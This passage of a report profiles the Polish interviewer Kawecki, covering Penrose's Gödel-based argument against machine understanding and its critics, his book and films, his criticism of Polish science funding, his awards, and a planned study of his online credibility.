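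His main reason is a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It applies to any system F of axioms and rules that a computer could apply and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a statement about whole numbers, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F is consistent, meaning it never contradicts itself, then it cannot prove G, so G is true.

Penrose then argues that a mathematician who trusts F can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, although F cannot prove it. If F contained everything this mathematician could ever establish, the mathematician would be both able and unable to establish G, which is impossible. He concludes that no algorithm can reproduce mathematical understanding, and that conscious thought must therefore depend on physics that no computer can calculate.

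Most logicians reject this, usually objecting to the word "trusts". Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and a computer can prove that too. To go further, the mathematician would have to know that the algorithm behind their own thinking is consistent. People make mistakes, and nobody has seen such an algorithm written down. A human mind could therefore be a computer that is unable to establish that its own program is consistent.

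None of this was new in 2025. LSE's *new article godel and the nature of the mind* (2024) reports that the philosopher Wesley Wrigley had argued in an online magazine the year before that Gödel's theorems do not show that the mind is non-computational. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the dangers of AI, then spent almost an hour and a half criticizing the interview. In the notes to the episode, Metacast's *Roger Penrose is WRONG about Gödel's Theorem and AI Consciousness*, he asks how someone like Penrose can "be so wrong". He also discusses Penrose's views on the Turing test, AI risk and the idea that consciousness comes from the collapse of the quantum wave function.

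Shapira criticizes the guest, Penrose, rather than Kawecki. The summaries omit Kawecki's questions, so it is unclear from them whether he should have challenged Penrose harder. He did at least present the opposing view. According to TubeGraph, another video on the channel covers the computer scientist Tomasz Czajka's counter-arguments.

The new proofs that AI systems have found do not refute Penrose, because his argument is about what an algorithm could ever establish, not whether it can find a particular proof. But they do make it hard to defend comparing these systems to students who merely repeat their lessons.

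### *Titans*

The book is a collection of interviews. Holistic News' *The Limits of Understanding the World* gives its English title as *Titans: Outstanding Scientists and Visionaries on the Limits of Knowledge*. The Polish title, publisher and date are unclear. GSpeakers calls it a bestseller but gives no sales figures.

In her Holistic News article, Patrycja Krzeszowska describes conversations with specialists in AI, mathematics and technology. In her reading, none of them claims to know where the limits of human understanding lie. One guest describes language models as machines that are brilliant at predicting patterns but have no awareness. She also discusses what life is and whether scientists may alter the genes of embryos, and finds the experts cautious on both questions.

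Her article is closer to an essay inspired by the book than to a review. She doesn't quote the interviews directly, and the positions she cites from Penrose and the physicist David Deutsch are ones they have held for years, so it is not certain that either comes from the book. She also doesn't assess Kawecki as an interviewer. If her summary is fair, the book's theme is close to that of the Penrose interview, which is what people can know and whether a machine can know it too.

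### The films

GSpeakers credits Kawecki as co-author of two documentaries, *The Master* and *The Greatest Mind on Earth*. It gives no subject, length or year for either, and "co-author" could mean anything from writing the script to conducting the interviews.

The third film, *The Godmother of Silicon Valley*, is much better documented. It is a 37-minute portrait of Esther Wojcicki, a teacher of English and journalism at Palo Alto High School in California. The Computer History Museum announced a screening in Mountain View for 2 June 2026, followed by a Q&A with Wojcicki and Kawecki. The museum names This is the World as the documentary studio and Kawecki as "executive director", which is not a standard film credit. It could mean that he directed the film, or that he ran the production while someone else directed.

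Wojcicki is the mother of Susan Wojcicki, the late head of YouTube; Anne Wojcicki, co-founder of the genetic testing company 23andMe; and Janet Wojcicki, an anthropologist and epidemiologist. Her teaching is based on letting pupils fail and try again. "You couldn't get a bad grade in my class," she told Fortune's podcast, because pupils could revise their work until it was right. *‘Godmother of Silicon Valley’ Esther Wojcicki* (Munis, 2026) also describes her rules for parents, which she sums up as TRICK: trust, respect, independence, collaboration and kindness.

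According to the museum, the film shows that Wojcicki's methods helped form a way of thinking that spread from her classroom into the technology industry. This has some support, since two of her daughters went on to run technology companies. But it is doubtful that Silicon Valley's culture came from her classroom, because Intel and Apple were already large companies when she began teaching in Palo Alto in 1984. The success of her children and pupils is also weak evidence for her methods, because the school was surrounded by engineers and professors, and many of its pupils would have done well anyway.

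GSpeakers advertises a "cast" that includes the actor James Franco. Munis mentions that Franco was one of Wojcicki's pupils, so he presumably appears as himself. Wojcicki's late husband, the physicist Stanley Wojcicki, was born in Warsaw. That Polish connection would suit Kawecki, who promotes "what is Polish and innovative", according to his biography for Europejski Kongres Finansowy.

### What he thinks is wrong with Polish science

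Kawecki's fullest statement of his own views is the TVP.Info interview with Krężelok. He began by calling Polish quantum physics excellent, naming Piotr Wcisło in Toruń, who searches for dark matter, and Michał Parniak, who leads a quantum optics group in Warsaw. But he called Poland's scientific institutions "completely inefficient" and said the money did not reach the talent.

His main example was the National Centre for Research and Development (NCBR), the state agency for applied research. He said the act on the Polish language allowed it to accept applications only in Polish, so only Polish experts could assess them. Poland has no experts in some very new fields, so people who don't know the field judge the applications, and weak projects get funded instead of good ones. He put the agency's resources at tens of millions of złoty, but it distributes billions, which if anything strengthens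 his argument.

He also objected to the reviewers' anonymity. A start-up or university that asks who assessed its application receives only a number, and it does not learn the reviewer's name even if it speaks to them by phone. In his view, this means nobody is responsible for a careless assessment.

The case for foreign experts is good, and the idea is clearly workable, because Poland's agency for basic research already takes project descriptions in English and sends them to reviewers abroad. The case against anonymity is weaker. Funding agencies in many countries hide reviewers' names so that reviewers can reject a powerful colleague's project without fear of revenge. This matters more in a small scientific community where everyone knows everyone. An agency can also hold its reviewers to account without telling applicants who they are. Kawecki said later in the interview that scientists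 must be able to criticise a minister without losing their jobs, and reviewers need much the same protection.

He gave no example of a project that the NCBR had wrongly funded or refused, so only his word supports his account of the extent of the damage. TVP.Info published no reply from the agency.

Kawecki's second proposal was a system for finding exceptionally gifted children in primary school. He said that some 12- to 14-year-olds already think more abstractly than their mathematics teachers, and that universities should offer them courses and meetings with scientists, as they do in the United States. He added that people of genius are said to make up as much as 8% of American society. He was probably thinking of school programmes for the gifted, which take in roughly 6 or 7% of American pupils, very few of whom are geniuses. A programme for 8% of children would be a large part of the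 school system, while one for real prodigies could consist of a few university tutors.

The third demand was autonomy. He thought that scientists had not felt safe or listened to under Wieczorek, the outgoing minister, and that the previous government had tried to bring ideology into research. He counted the forced change of management at IDEAS NCBR, a state-funded AI research centre, among the politicians' failures. He also criticized scientists' own institutions as rigid, hierarchical and unwilling to change, and pointed out how few women hold senior posts in them, citing the Polish Academy of Sciences as an example.

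Kielak had given Kawecki a different diagnosis. He saw no great gap between Polish and foreign universities, and he praised the academy's mathematicians in Warsaw, who do research without having to teach. He thought the biggest problem was pay, because universities cannot compete with banks or with companies like Google for talented graduates. Kawecki complained that Poland spends too little on science, but none of his three proposals would raise salaries.

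### His own views on technology and AI

Kawecki has interviewed so many people about AI that their opinions are easy to mistake for his. He filmed Penrose, who believes that computers will never understand anything, but that doesn't mean Kawecki agrees. He also interviewed Kielak, who thinks nearly the opposite.

Very few statements by Kawecki about the risks of AI or how governments should regulate it are on record, and none has been found from 2025 or 2026. His biography for Europejski Kongres Finansowy describes technology as a tool that people should use to change the world for the better, which few would dispute. He was more pessimistic at Infoshare in 2020, where he warned of a "tech jungle" ruled by the strongest. The warning implies that someone should restrain them, but he doesn't say who or how in the quoted passage.

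His most specific and oldest position dates from his time as an official, when he suggested that Polish laws should permit automated profiling if they included safeguards for the people affected. He was advising on how to apply the GDPR, years before ChatGPT, and may have changed his mind since.

### Awards

Kawecki's best-supported media prize is the Grand Video Award. Europejski Kongres Finansowy and GSpeakers both credit him with it, and GSpeakers dates it to 2024. The trade magazine *Press* gives the award through a national competition for creative and original video. The competition includes music videos and reached its tenth edition in 2024, according to Krzysztof Kieślowski Film School's *Grand Video Awards Nomination for a Video by Our Alumni!* (2024).

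Oxford Mathematics provides indirect support. It reported that Kielak had won the "Video Conversation" category of what it called "Poland's YouTube Oscars" with a video in Polish. The notice doesn't mention Kawecki, but the video was very likely their interview, as few Polish channels film long conversations with Oxford mathematicians. The date is less certain, because an interview from early 2023 would more naturally have competed that autumn. Either GSpeakers has the year wrong or Kawecki won for something else in 2024.

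GSpeakers also claims Grand Press nominations for 2024 and 2025, and calls the prize the regional equivalent of the Pulitzer. The prize is respected, but it is Polish rather than regional, and the same magazine awards it. No list of nominees from *Press* has been found to confirm either year. The agency also mentions "repeated accreditation from the Nobel Committee", which is presumably the press pass that reporters covering the Nobel Prize normally receive. The other two awards it lists, a fintech prize from 2022 and an economic award for small and medium-sized firms from 2024, are for business rather than journalism.

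### A study of how he earns trust

Kawecki has also become a subject of research. The National Science Centre, the state agency for basic research, lists a project by Robert Radziej on how leading Polish science communicators build and keep their authority online. Radziej chose to study Kawecki, the physicist Tomasz Rożek, and Paulina Górska, who covers climate and the environment. He plans to analyse 300 to 500 posts from platforms including YouTube, Instagram and LinkedIn, and to interview some of the communicators at length.

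The project examines how they make themselves credible, reconcile accuracy with popularity, and respond to pressure to simplify. Radziej will look at their arguments, wording and images, and at how each platform rewards short, emotional posts with likes and shares. The published description is a plan with no findings, and it includes no survey of viewers. The study should therefore be able to show which techniques Kawecki uses to appear trustworthy, but it will have much less evidence of whether they work.

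Radziej classifies Kawecki under law and digital technologies, the fields in which he is qualified. But his best-known interviews are about mathematics, physics and consciousness, in which he has no training. Unlike Rożek, who can check a physicist's claim against his own education, Kawecki has to rely on his guests' authority. Penrose's Nobel Prize in physics, for example, does not guarantee that his logic is right when he discusses Gödel.
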